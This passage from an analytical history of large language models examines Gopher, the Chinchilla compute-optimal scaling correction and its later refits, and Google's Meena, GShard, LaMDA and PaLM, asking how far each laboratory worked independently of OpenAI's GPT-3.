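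To check each step, they trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on small samples of the data. Applying the quality rules and removing duplicates both made the models better at predicting text from other sources. Models trained on the finished MassiveWeb also did better than those trained on C4 or on an open imitation of GPT-2's web text. To choose the mixture, they compared seven combinations of web pages, books, C4 and news.

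### Results, and whether data or size explains them

Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks. Of these, 124 had published scores from earlier language models, and Gopher beat the best score on 100 of them, or about 81%. Most of the 152 tasks came from two collections, with 57 from MMLU and 62 from BIG-bench, a set of tests from many contributors.

The gains were largest where a task depended on knowledge or reading. On MMLU as a whole, Gopher scored 60%, against 44% for GPT-3 and an estimated 90% for human experts. On a reading test for high-school pupils, it scored 72%, against 48% for Megatron-Turing NLG, which has almost twice as many parameters. Gopher did less well at common-sense questions, where Megatron-Turing NLG was slightly ahead on three well-known tests. Gopher also did worse than the best earlier model on 8 of 19 tests of text prediction.

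The smaller models were trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, so the team could isolate the effect of size. Gopher, with about 40 times as many parameters as the next largest, beat the best of the smaller models by more than 25% on 79 tasks, by less on 57, and did no better on the other 16. Size helped least in mathematics, logic and common sense, and a smaller model outperformed Gopher on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. The team concluded in 2021 that size alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

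Gopher's data was mostly DeepMind's own work, while its recipe was mostly borrowed, so it matters here how much of its lead over GPT-3 came from the data. The question came up again in 2026, in an online debate about how much better algorithms have contributed to language models. Gopher had done better on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, than two later models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. One participant thought the data could well be the reason, since MassiveText, Gopher's training data, has some 20 times as much book text as the Pile and far more news, presumably thanks to Google's archives. The participant allowed that better-tuned settings or unpublished tricks would also explain the result.

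The factor of 20 overstates the difference, though, because it compares the sizes of the collections rather than the amounts used in training. Books made up 27% of Gopher's 300 billion training tokens, or roughly 340 gigabytes of text, which is about three times the amount of book text in the Pile.

The reading test gives a better idea of how much data and size each contributed. DeepMind's model with 7.1 billion parameters scored only 31% on the high-school version, little better than guessing, so the data was not enough without size. GPT-3 scored 47% with 175 billion parameters. Gopher was 1.6 times larger and scored 25 points higher, a gain that size alone is very unlikely to explain. Data probably explains much of it, but nobody trained a model of Gopher's size on OpenAI's text to settle the matter.

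### Was DeepMind independent of OpenAI?

Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that the people who worked on Gopher had begun to scale up language models soon after he arrived, months before GPT-3 became public. They wanted the models for safety research. In one scheme, called debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. In others, a system breaks a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. Both kinds need a model that can follow an argument in ordinary language. The Gopher paper also names safety as a central motivation, and DeepMind soon tried the model as a conversational assistant. So the programme had its own purpose and did not begin as a response to GPT-3.

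But Irving added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against full independence. It suggests that a project already existed and that the news from OpenAI made it larger or faster. It is also one person's recollection, and Irving did not make clear whether the push came from rumours before publication, the paper in May or the excitement in July.

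The early start is also weaker evidence of independence than it first appears, because Irving had come from OpenAI. In September 2019 OpenAI researchers published a paper on training language models from human preferences. Irving was one of its eight authors, and five of the others later co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. If Cottier's guess is right, GPT-3 finished training at about the time Irving left. He is not an author of the GPT-3 paper or of OpenAI's scaling laws, and there is no public evidence that he passed on anything confidential. But he had worked closely with that group and probably knew how seriously it took scaling. Rae and colleagues list him among the six people who designed Gopher and its training. Because the programme began "soon after" he arrived, it was independent of the GPT-3 paper, but perhaps not of OpenAI.

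The timetable does not settle the question. DeepMind had more than five months between the GPT-3 paper and the start of its own training run, and Cottier estimates that a laboratory already training models of GPT-2's size might prepare a run like GPT-3's in two months. DeepMind could therefore have planned all of Gopher after reading about GPT-3, but it could also have been working towards it since the previous autumn.

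According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's study, DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the engineers and the ability to collect the data. They seem to have been held back by not knowing how useful a large language model would be and how predictably it would improve with size. Irving's account suggests that some researchers were already convinced, even if DeepMind as a whole was not, and that GPT-3 helped them get support.

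Later histories of DeepMind fit that picture. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), written with unusual access to DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, presents the company's story as mainly about games and science. It quotes a speaker, probably Hassabis, who says that training on trillions of words might have produced something "pathetic", and that this is what he would have expected. Gwern, too, thought in 2020 that DeepMind did not believe in scaling. *Book Review*, a 2026 essay on Mallaby's book in the newsletter Millicosm, argues that language models were never central to strategy at Google and DeepMind the way they were at OpenAI. It goes from AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, to the later model Chinchilla without mentioning Gopher. The decisive order from above seems to have come only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries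 of physics*, drawing on Mallaby's book, recounts that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then demanded that DeepMind turn to building a large language model of its own.

If the leadership was that lukewarm, an outside success would have been a strong argument for a large training budget in the summer of 2020. However, none of these accounts says when DeepMind decided to train Gopher or who approved it. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says DeepMind had secretly "replicated/surpassed" GPT-3 within the year. Gopher did surpass GPT-3 on most tests, but DeepMind changed too much for it to be a replication, and Cottier classes it as follow-up work.

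The most useful missing fact is how large a model DeepMind was planning in the spring of 2020. If it was already planning for 100 billion parameters or more, GPT-3 only led it to build the model sooner. If it was planning something like Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model, GPT-3 changed what it was trying to build.

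## Chinchilla and the error the laboratories shared

In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that its model Gopher was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and that rival laboratories had made the same mistake. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and text. They calculated that Gopher's compute would have been better spent on a model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as many tokens. They built that model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on almost every test.

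A shared mistake can be better evidence than a shared success of whether laboratories worked independently. Laboratories that all get something right may each have found it by experiment, but if they all make the same mistake when they could easily have made others, they probably got it from a common source. Editors of ancient texts use this reasoning to work out which manuscripts descend from one lost copy.

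### Three estimates of the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size in three ways.

One estimate used training curves. The team trained each size of model four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they found the model with the lowest loss, and then fitted a trend to those models.

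Another approach used nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The team trained models of many sizes on each budget, which meant training larger models on fewer tokens. For each budget, the plot of final loss against model size forms a valley, with the best size at the bottom. The smallest models do worse because they have too few parameters, and the largest because they were trained on too little text.

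The last estimate came from fitting a single formula to all the final losses:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Rosenfeld's group had used this form for much smaller models in 2019. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. For a given amount of training compute, C = 6 × N × D, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)).

| Estimate | Best model size grows as | Best amount of text grows as |
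|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| OpenAI's rule of 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

Under DeepMind's rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about three times as large and train it on about three times as much text. Under OpenAI's rule, most of the extra compute would go into size. The DeepMind team also compared the two rules directly at 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI's rule gave a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, and DeepMind's gave one of about 2.8 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

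### Chinchilla against Gopher

The estimates for Gopher's compute ranged from 40 to about 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose 70 billion for Chinchilla and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model has 80 layers, like Gopher, but each is half as wide. Its training text came from the same MassiveText collection in slightly different proportions.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
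| MMLU (57 exams) | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% |
| BIG-bench (62 tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% | – |
| Reading, high-school level | 82.3% | 71.6% | 46.8% |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 74.9% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% |

GPT-3's reading score is not strictly comparable, because OpenAI used a different prompt format. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU exams and on all but four of the BIG-bench tasks. Several of the exceptions involved mathematics or formal logic. Chinchilla's MMLU score in March 2022 was already above the 63% that forecasters had expected for June 2023.

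Besides changing the proportions, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a better version of the training algorithm and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone lowered the loss, so some of Chinchilla's lead must come from them. With only two large runs to compare, the team could not say how much. The case for different proportions rests mainly on the 400 smaller runs.

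### How well the correction has held up

Other researchers have since found mistakes in DeepMind's paper too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The original team confirmed that the discrepancy arose because they had averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them up, which made the value so small that their software stopped searching too early. The new fit gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the two other estimates.

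Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's appendix differ by up to 15% from what the listed model dimensions imply. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed at about 20 each time.

Twenty is still an approximate figure. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for better text. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices in training and curve fitting can lead to quite different conclusions, and that many papers leave out the details needed to check them. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper by Czech and colleagues from the same year on systematic biases that arise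 when the fixed-budget method fits parabolas to the valleys.

OpenAI's formula has done worse than DeepMind's. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both formulas to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. DeepMind's formula accounted for 78% of the variation in loss and OpenAI's for 50%.

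### What the rule implies for each model

With 20 tokens per parameter, the best size follows from the compute alone. Replacing D with 20 × N gives:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

N = √(C / 120)

Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's compute at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing by 120 gives 4.8 × 10^21, and the square root of that gives a model of about 69 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Rae and colleagues had given a slightly higher figure for Gopher's compute, but taking the square root makes the difference unimportant. For GPT-3, the same calculation from 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP gives about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. OpenAI had made its model more than three times too large and trained it on less than a third of that many tokens.

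The table applies the rule to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues compared, with compute calculated as 6 × N × D. LaMDA is a conversational model from Google.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 52 billion |
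| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 34 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 70 billion |

The formula as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it gives a rough estimate of how much compute the error wasted. Its constants describe DeepMind's text, so the results for other laboratories' models are only indicative. A well-proportioned model could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute, Gopher's with about half, and Megatron-Turing NLG's with about a third. The difference in loss was tiny, since the formula gives 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.99 for a well-proportioned model trained with the same compute. The loss also kept falling as laboratories built larger models, so they could have discovered the waste only by training a smaller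 model for longer and comparing the two.

"Best" here means the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. But a company with many users also pays to run the model, and a smaller one is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter for this reason. If the cost of running the models is included, the early ones were even further from the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

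### Where the 300 billion tokens came from

GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher were all trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trace this practice to two OpenAI papers, one on scaling laws and one on GPT-3.

Under the scaling laws, the best model for GPT-3's compute would have 300 to 500 billion parameters, which would leave enough compute for only about 105 to 175 billion training tokens. A rival that had read the scaling laws but not the GPT-3 paper would therefore have had no particular reason to choose 300 billion tokens.

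The amount of training text also didn't grow with compute as it should have under OpenAI's scaling law. Megatron-Turing NLG took about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. By OpenAI's exponents, it should have been trained on about 30% more text, but Microsoft and Nvidia used 10% less. Those two companies and DeepMind kept the amount of text near GPT-3's level and put nearly all their additional compute into model size, a larger share than even OpenAI's rule would allot.

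DeepMind had more text than it used, so scarcity does not explain its choice of 300 billion tokens. It might have picked the same round number as OpenAI by coincidence. A laboratory might also have chosen that number to compare its model with GPT-3 on equal terms. That would have been a sensible reason, but the number would still have come from OpenAI's model.

LaMDA had nearly as few tokens per parameter as Gopher, but it was not trained on 300 billion tokens. The low ratio was therefore more widespread than the 300 billion figure, and it could have come from the scaling laws, the GPT-3 paper, or a belief that size mattered most. The 300 billion figure is much more specific evidence of the GPT-3 paper's influence.

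Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that OpenAI's scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, including Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG. Their list is weak evidence of that influence, because it also includes Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which came out four months before OpenAI published the law.

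### Why OpenAI's rule was wrong

Alternatively, each laboratory may have made the mistake independently because they all faced the same technical pitfall. How plausible this is depends on what the pitfall was.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each step of training changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start and then lower it until the run ends. OpenAI had planned the decline for runs of about 130 billion tokens and used measurements from partway through, before the learning rate had come down, as the results of shorter runs. This made short runs look worse than they would have if the decline had been planned for their length. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the trend bends slightly as models grow.

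This explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation in how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI left out the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. This makes almost no difference in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but in one with about 10 million other parameters, the tables account for half the total. Pearce and Song took DeepMind's own formula, removed the tables from the count, and simulated models in OpenAI's size range. The exponent for model size rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with the tables counted and 0.74 without them.

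Porian and colleagues repeated OpenAI's study with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and corrected one thing at a time. OpenAI's raw exponent was 0.88, and an adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's study, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
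| Lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and other settings for each model size | 0.50 |

Omitting the last layer, which turns the network's output back into token predictions, left up to about 90% of the compute in the smallest models uncounted. The warm-up was so long that some small models reached their best use of compute before it ended. DeepMind's proposed remedy, matching the decline in the learning rate to each run, moved the exponent by only 0.03. For the final row, Porian and colleagues dropped the decline and still arrived at DeepMind's rule.

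Researchers have not quite agreed on which of these causes matters most. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rank tuning first in *Small-Scale Experiments*. In their models of 4 to 34 million parameters, no scaling law was visible after they tried four combinations of settings at each size, and an accurate one appeared only after 256. They also found that different ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. But they mainly tested how well a law predicts the loss of larger models. A law can predict loss fairly well and still give a poor split of the compute budget between model size and data, so their result does not refute Pearce and Song.

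### Could each laboratory have made the mistake alone?

None of these causes was specific to OpenAI. Any team that experimented on small models, left out the token tables and used standard settings could have reached the same wrong exponent. OpenAI repeated the error in 2020, when it extended its laws to images and other kinds of data. According to Porian and colleagues, that study had the same problems with counting and warm-up and produced roughly the same result. But Jared Kaplan helped write both papers, so the second does not count as an independent error.

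The other laboratories could have made the error separately only if each had done its own study of how to divide compute between model size and training text. There is no public sign of such a study at AI21, Microsoft or Nvidia. A private study is possible, but it would not explain the 300 billion tokens, because a laboratory that had derived its own mistaken law would have calculated a different amount of text.

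There is some evidence that the assumption persisted at DeepMind. In 2022 a group there published scaling laws for sparse models, and Hoffmann and colleagues remark that this study, like OpenAI's, used a fixed number of training tokens. Three of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and Arthur Mensch, had also worked on the sparse-model study, so they had recently worked under the assumption they helped correct.

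The most likely explanation is that the laboratories borrowed OpenAI's proportions, directly or at second hand, and did not check them. They had enough compute to check. All the experiments by Porian and colleagues took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1% of the compute for GPT-3. Porian and colleagues had the benefit of already knowing the answer, but even a search ten times as large would have used less compute than the wrong proportions wasted on a single model like Gopher.

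These laboratories were not independent of OpenAI in one design decision, how much text to train on. That does not show why they wanted a large model or whether they would have built one anyway.

### Was the correction itself a multiple?

A result Baidu published in 2017 gave reason to doubt OpenAI's rule. Baidu had found that the best model size (N) grows as about D^0.7, where D is the amount of training text. If that holds and compute (C) is proportional to N × D, then model size should grow as C^0.41 and text as C^0.59, which is closer to DeepMind's answer than OpenAI's rule is. This was not an earlier discovery of the correction, because Baidu had asked which size suits a given amount of text rather than a given amount of compute.

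Another hint came from DeepMind's own work on retrieval, led by Borgeaud. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that looking up passages raises the number of tokens a model draws on about tenfold, and they took the method's success as a sign that performance might depend on data more than people had thought.

No other laboratory is known to have published the correction before March 2022. Close observers treated it as news. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, Gwern predicted that Chinchilla would keep dense models from growing larger than PaLM, Google's April 2022 model.

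The only sign that someone else may have known comes from OpenAI. In 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an online meetup that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI*. For a dense model of fixed size, more training compute means training on more tokens, as DeepMind recommended some months later. Altman also said people would be surprised by how much models could improve without more parameters.

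The source is weak. The Decoder relied on one attendee's notes, which the attendee later withdrew at Altman's request, and no recording exists. Altman expected the progress to come mainly from better data, algorithms and fine-tuning, so his remark may not reflect a new scaling law. OpenAI was also selling access to GPT-3 by then and had a commercial reason to keep its next model small. If its researchers had worked out the better proportions by 2021, the correction was a multiple discovery that only one of the two laboratories published. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how much text it was trained on, so outsiders could not check whether the model followed the plan.

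## Google's PaLM and the models before it

Google researchers invented the transformer, and the company designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Yet Google's research division, as distinct from DeepMind, did not announce a dense general-purpose model larger than GPT-3 until April 2022, when it presented PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. The models it trained before then show that it had enough computing power by the end of 2019 to train a model like GPT-3, and that its researchers were using that power to pursue other ideas.

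### A chatbot with a third of GPT-3's compute

Meena, the chatbot that Google announced in January 2020, has 2.6 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has about 67 times as many. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports that Meena was trained for 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores (1,024 chips). *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which used Google's own measurements, dates the run to December 2019 and puts its compute at 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a third of GPT-3's.

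Meena used so much compute despite its small size because it went through its training text 164 times. The text was 61 billion tokens of public social media conversations, so the run covered about 10 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. With the same compute and GPT-3's ratio of parameters to training tokens, Google could have trained a model of roughly 100 billion parameters five months before OpenAI's paper came out. The engineering would have been harder, though, because a model that large has to be divided among many chips, while the team made Meena about as large as the memory of a single core allowed.

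Google also had part of the argument for scaling. Adiwardana and colleagues asked whether enlarging a model and its training data was enough to make a good chatbot, or whether the model had to be combined with other components. Human raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the score was the average of the two percentages. Meena scored 72%, or 79% with some filtering and tuning, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best rival chatbots. Across versions of Meena, the score rose almost in a straight line as prediction error fell (R² = 0.93). Google therefore had evidence that lower prediction error made models more useful, at least for conversation. OpenAI's scaling-law paper, released the same month, left open whether it would.

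But the team trained and tested Meena only on conversation. The team did not train a model on all kinds of text and try few-shot prompting, and without that experiment, more compute would not have led Google to GPT-3's main result.

### Sparse models with up to 1.5 trillion parameters

Another group at Google was already building models with hundreds of billions of parameters, using a method that needed less computation. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 600 billion parameters that translates 100 languages into English. Google trained it in April 2020, so it cannot have been a response to the GPT-3 paper.

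Each layer of an ordinary transformer passes every token through a feed-forward network, a block of calculations that holds much of the layer's parameters. In every other layer, GShard replaces this block with many alternative ones, called experts. A small gating network scores the experts for each token and sends the token to at most two of them. The result is a weighted sum:

output = G_1 × E_1(x) + G_2 × E_2(x) + … + G_n × E_n(x)

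Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and G_i is the weight the gating network assigns to that expert. All but one or two of the weights are zero, and the computer skips those experts. Adding experts therefore adds parameters but hardly any computation per token.

The gating network tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others untrained. To counter this, Lepikhin and colleagues limited how many tokens each expert could take and added a term to the loss that penalised uneven use. If both of a token's chosen experts were full, the token passed to the next layer unchanged.

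Making the model 16 times larger, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion parameters, increased the machine time needed for training by a factor of only 3.6. The team also trained a dense model with 2.3 billion parameters, which took more than ten times as much machine time as the 600-billion-parameter model and translated less well.

In October 2020 Google trained an even larger sparse model, the Switch Transformer, with 1.5 trillion parameters. The table uses Patterson and colleagues' figures for these models. The fourth column is derived from the share of each model's parameters that is active on a token.

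| Model | When it ran | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | September 2019 | 11 billion | 11 billion | 4.05 × 10^22 | 13% |
| Meena | December 2019 | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion | 1.12 × 10^23 | 36% |
| GShard | April 2020 | 619 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.33 × 10^22 | 4% |
| Switch Transformer | October 2020 | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | 8.22 × 10^22 | 26% |
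| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 100% |

The Switch Transformer has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3. But it took only about a quarter of the compute, because it uses about 1.5 billion parameters on each token, as many as GPT-2 has in total.

The date for GPT-3 conflicts with Cottier's guess that OpenAI finished training it around October 2019. If Patterson and colleagues are right, Google trained Meena before OpenAI trained GPT-3, and OpenAI kept its model private for less than seven months. They got some of their GPT-3 figures from OpenAI but do not list the date among these, and they may have used the year of publication.

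Google's sparse models came from its own earlier work. Their expert layers go back to a 2017 paper led by Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who also helped invent the transformer and worked on GShard. So Google was pursuing very large models independently of GPT-3, but they were a different kind of model, and GShard was built for a single task.

Some at Google still favoured sparse models long after GPT-3 appeared. In April 2021 Patterson and colleagues, who included Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, argued that large sparse models could use less than a tenth of the energy of dense ones without losing accuracy. They calculated that GPT-3 had needed about 45 times as many processor-years as GShard. That comparison is weak evidence about which approach is better, because GShard only translates. GLaM, a sparse general-purpose model that Google announced in December 2021, was a more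 relevant test. By then few-shot prompting had become a standard way to judge general-purpose models.

### Why Google did not build its own GPT-3 in 2020

The fullest first-hand account comes from David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI, then led Google's work on large language models for about a year and left to start Adept in 2022. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a March 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Luan recalls waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3. Google had the chips and the inventors of the technology, and Shazeer had spoken publicly about wanting a trillion-parameter model, so Luan assumed that OpenAI was "probably just doing duplicative research" and that Google would finish first.

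After moving to Google, Luan concluded that the fear had been unfounded. Google's AI researchers shared their chips through an internal system called the Brain Credit Marketplace, where they spent credits on computing time at a price set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thinks Google would have beaten OpenAI easily if its managers had given Shazeer half of the company's TPUs.

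Luan's account partly answers whether the OpenAI staff who worried about being scooped had good reason to. At least one senior person there, Luan, expected a multiple discovery and later learned from inside Google that it had not been close. But Luan was at OpenAI during the crucial months and saw Google's system only afterwards. Luan also tells the story as a lesson in the value of focus, which OpenAI had and Google lacked.

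The marketplace cannot be the whole explanation either. Training Meena took 1,024 chips for 30 days, and training the Switch Transformer took the same number for 27 days. Lepikhin and colleagues used 1,024 chips (2,048 cores) for six weeks to train a dense translation model just for comparison. So Google's researchers could get that many chips for a month or more. At the speed of the Meena run, GPT-3's computation would have taken 84 days on the same machine. The marketplace probably discouraged researchers from requesting that much, but it was only two or three times as much as they had obtained before.

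Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer who had worked on language models there, gave Cottier a similar assessment. Turc thought somebody else "would have inevitably reached the same scale" but could not guess when. Turc said Google "clearly had the resources to do it even before OpenAI", but that it was unclear whether Google would have made it a priority.

The chip figures support what Turc said about resources. The claim of inevitability is weaker evidence, because it gives no date and almost nothing could prove it wrong. Turc's remarks about priorities are the most useful, because they agree with Luan's account even though the two had different jobs and spoke to different interviewers. Gwern, an outside observer, had reached much the same view in 2020, describing Google's researchers as too practical for such an expensive speculation and GShard as something they could hope to use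 in Google Translate. None of the three knew of a plan at Google in early 2020 to train a general dense model with 100 billion or more parameters, and Luan was the best placed to hear of one later.

### LaMDA

Google's first dense model on the scale of GPT-3 was LaMDA, a successor to Meena. Google demonstrated it in May 2021 without stating its size and published the details the following January. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that the model had 137 billion parameters and took 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which they note is more than GPT-3 took.

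Google trained LaMDA on 1,024 TPUv3 chips, the same number and type that it had used for Meena in December 2019. The run lasted 58 days, compared with 30 for Meena, and used 56.5% of the chips' theoretical speed. The speeds that Patterson and colleagues give imply about 34% for Meena and 20% for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on Nvidia chips. Google therefore already had hardware that could train a model like GPT-3 in about two months, provided that its engineers could divide the model efficiently among the chips.

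Some of that engineering came from the sparse models. Seven of the nine people who wrote the GShard paper also helped write the LaMDA paper, as did several members of the Meena team. LaMDA's software used a later version of GShard's method for splitting a model across chips.

The change in design from Meena to LaMDA is more revealing than the change in compute. LaMDA took about three times as much compute as Meena but has more than 50 times as many parameters. Google also replaced Meena's two-part design, in which one part processed the conversation and the other generated the reply, with a single network that predicts the next token, as GPT-3 does. It broadened the training text too, so that LaMDA could serve as a general language model before Google fine-tuned it for conversation. Only half of the text came from public dialogues, and the rest was mostly web pages, code and Wikipedia.

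In their introduction, Thoppilan and colleagues describe GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples "thanks to scaling", add Meena's evidence that dialogue models also improve with size, and then write, "Inspired by these successes, we train LaMDA". They compare their way of preparing LaMDA for a new role to GPT-3's prompts, and thank Luan for help with the paper and the project. Google would probably have built a larger Meena in any case, but OpenAI very likely influenced the model's shape and Google's decision to train it on general text.

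LaMDA was trained on more tokens than the Chinchilla paper lists. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a figure of 168 billion, which would account for only about 40% of the compute Google reports. The reported compute corresponds to some 430 billion tokens, or somewhat fewer if it counts results recalculated during training, as DeepMind's figure for Gopher did. That is about three tokens per parameter, still far too few by DeepMind's later rule.

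### PaLM

In October 2021 Dean announced a plan called Pathways. At the time, developers usually trained a separate model for each purpose, but Dean wanted to "train a single model to do thousands or millions of things", as AIwire (2022) reported. Pathways was also the name of the software meant to make this possible.

Google groups its TPUs into pods, whose chips have fast direct links to one another. Programs written in JAX, which DeepMind had also used for Gopher, relied on those links and so could not grow beyond one pod. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that removed this limit. One central controller assigns work to the chips and moves data between pods over the data centre's ordinary network. In tests on 2,048 TPUs, the system kept the chips about as busy as the best existing software did. Barham and colleagues designed it with sparse and irregular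 models in mind, because existing systems worked best when every chip ran the same program in step.

PaLM, the first famous product of Pathways, was a conventional model, a dense network that predicts the next token. Google trained it on thousands of the newer TPUv4 chips in two pods. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) begin by crediting GPT-3 with first showing that large language models can learn from a few examples. They describe PaLM's design as a "well-studied, well-established recipe". Google had spent years on alternatives, but it used this recipe, which OpenAI had made famous, for its largest training run yet.

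PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens. By the usual formula, its compute was:

6 × (540 × 10^9) × (780 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24

That is eight times GPT-3's compute and more than 20 times Meena's. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), a later study that tested PaLM, reports that its training text was 50% social media conversations, 27% filtered web pages and 13% books, with the rest made up of code, Wikipedia and news. Google had already used this material for LaMDA and GLaM. The large share of conversation, about 390 billion tokens, distinguishes PaLM from GPT-3 and comes from Google's earlier work on chatbots.

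Google tested PaLM on hundreds of tasks, giving it only a few examples of each, and it beat the best earlier few-shot results on most of them, often by a wide margin. Performance improved with size, and the largest version could do things that smaller ones could not. Google highlighted PaLM's mathematical reasoning, coding and explanations of jokes. PaLM took its basic design and its main way of measuring success from the GPT line, while the two-pod training system and much of the data were Google's own. Cottier classes PaLM as follow-up work, and nothing in the announcement suggests otherwise.

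However, Google trained PaLM on 2.6 times as much text as GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. PaLM also has 3.1 times as many parameters, so Google divided the extra compute almost evenly between parameters and text. Under OpenAI's scaling law, the same increase in compute would have gone to about 4.6 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text. Google must have chosen PaLM's split before DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in March 2022, since PaLM came out only days later. An employee of an AI company also told Cottier, offhand, that Google had probably delayed PaLM's release by a couple of months.

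This was still not an independent discovery of DeepMind's rule. PaLM was trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter, slightly fewer than GPT-3. A team that knew the rule would have used the same compute to train a model of about 145 billion parameters.

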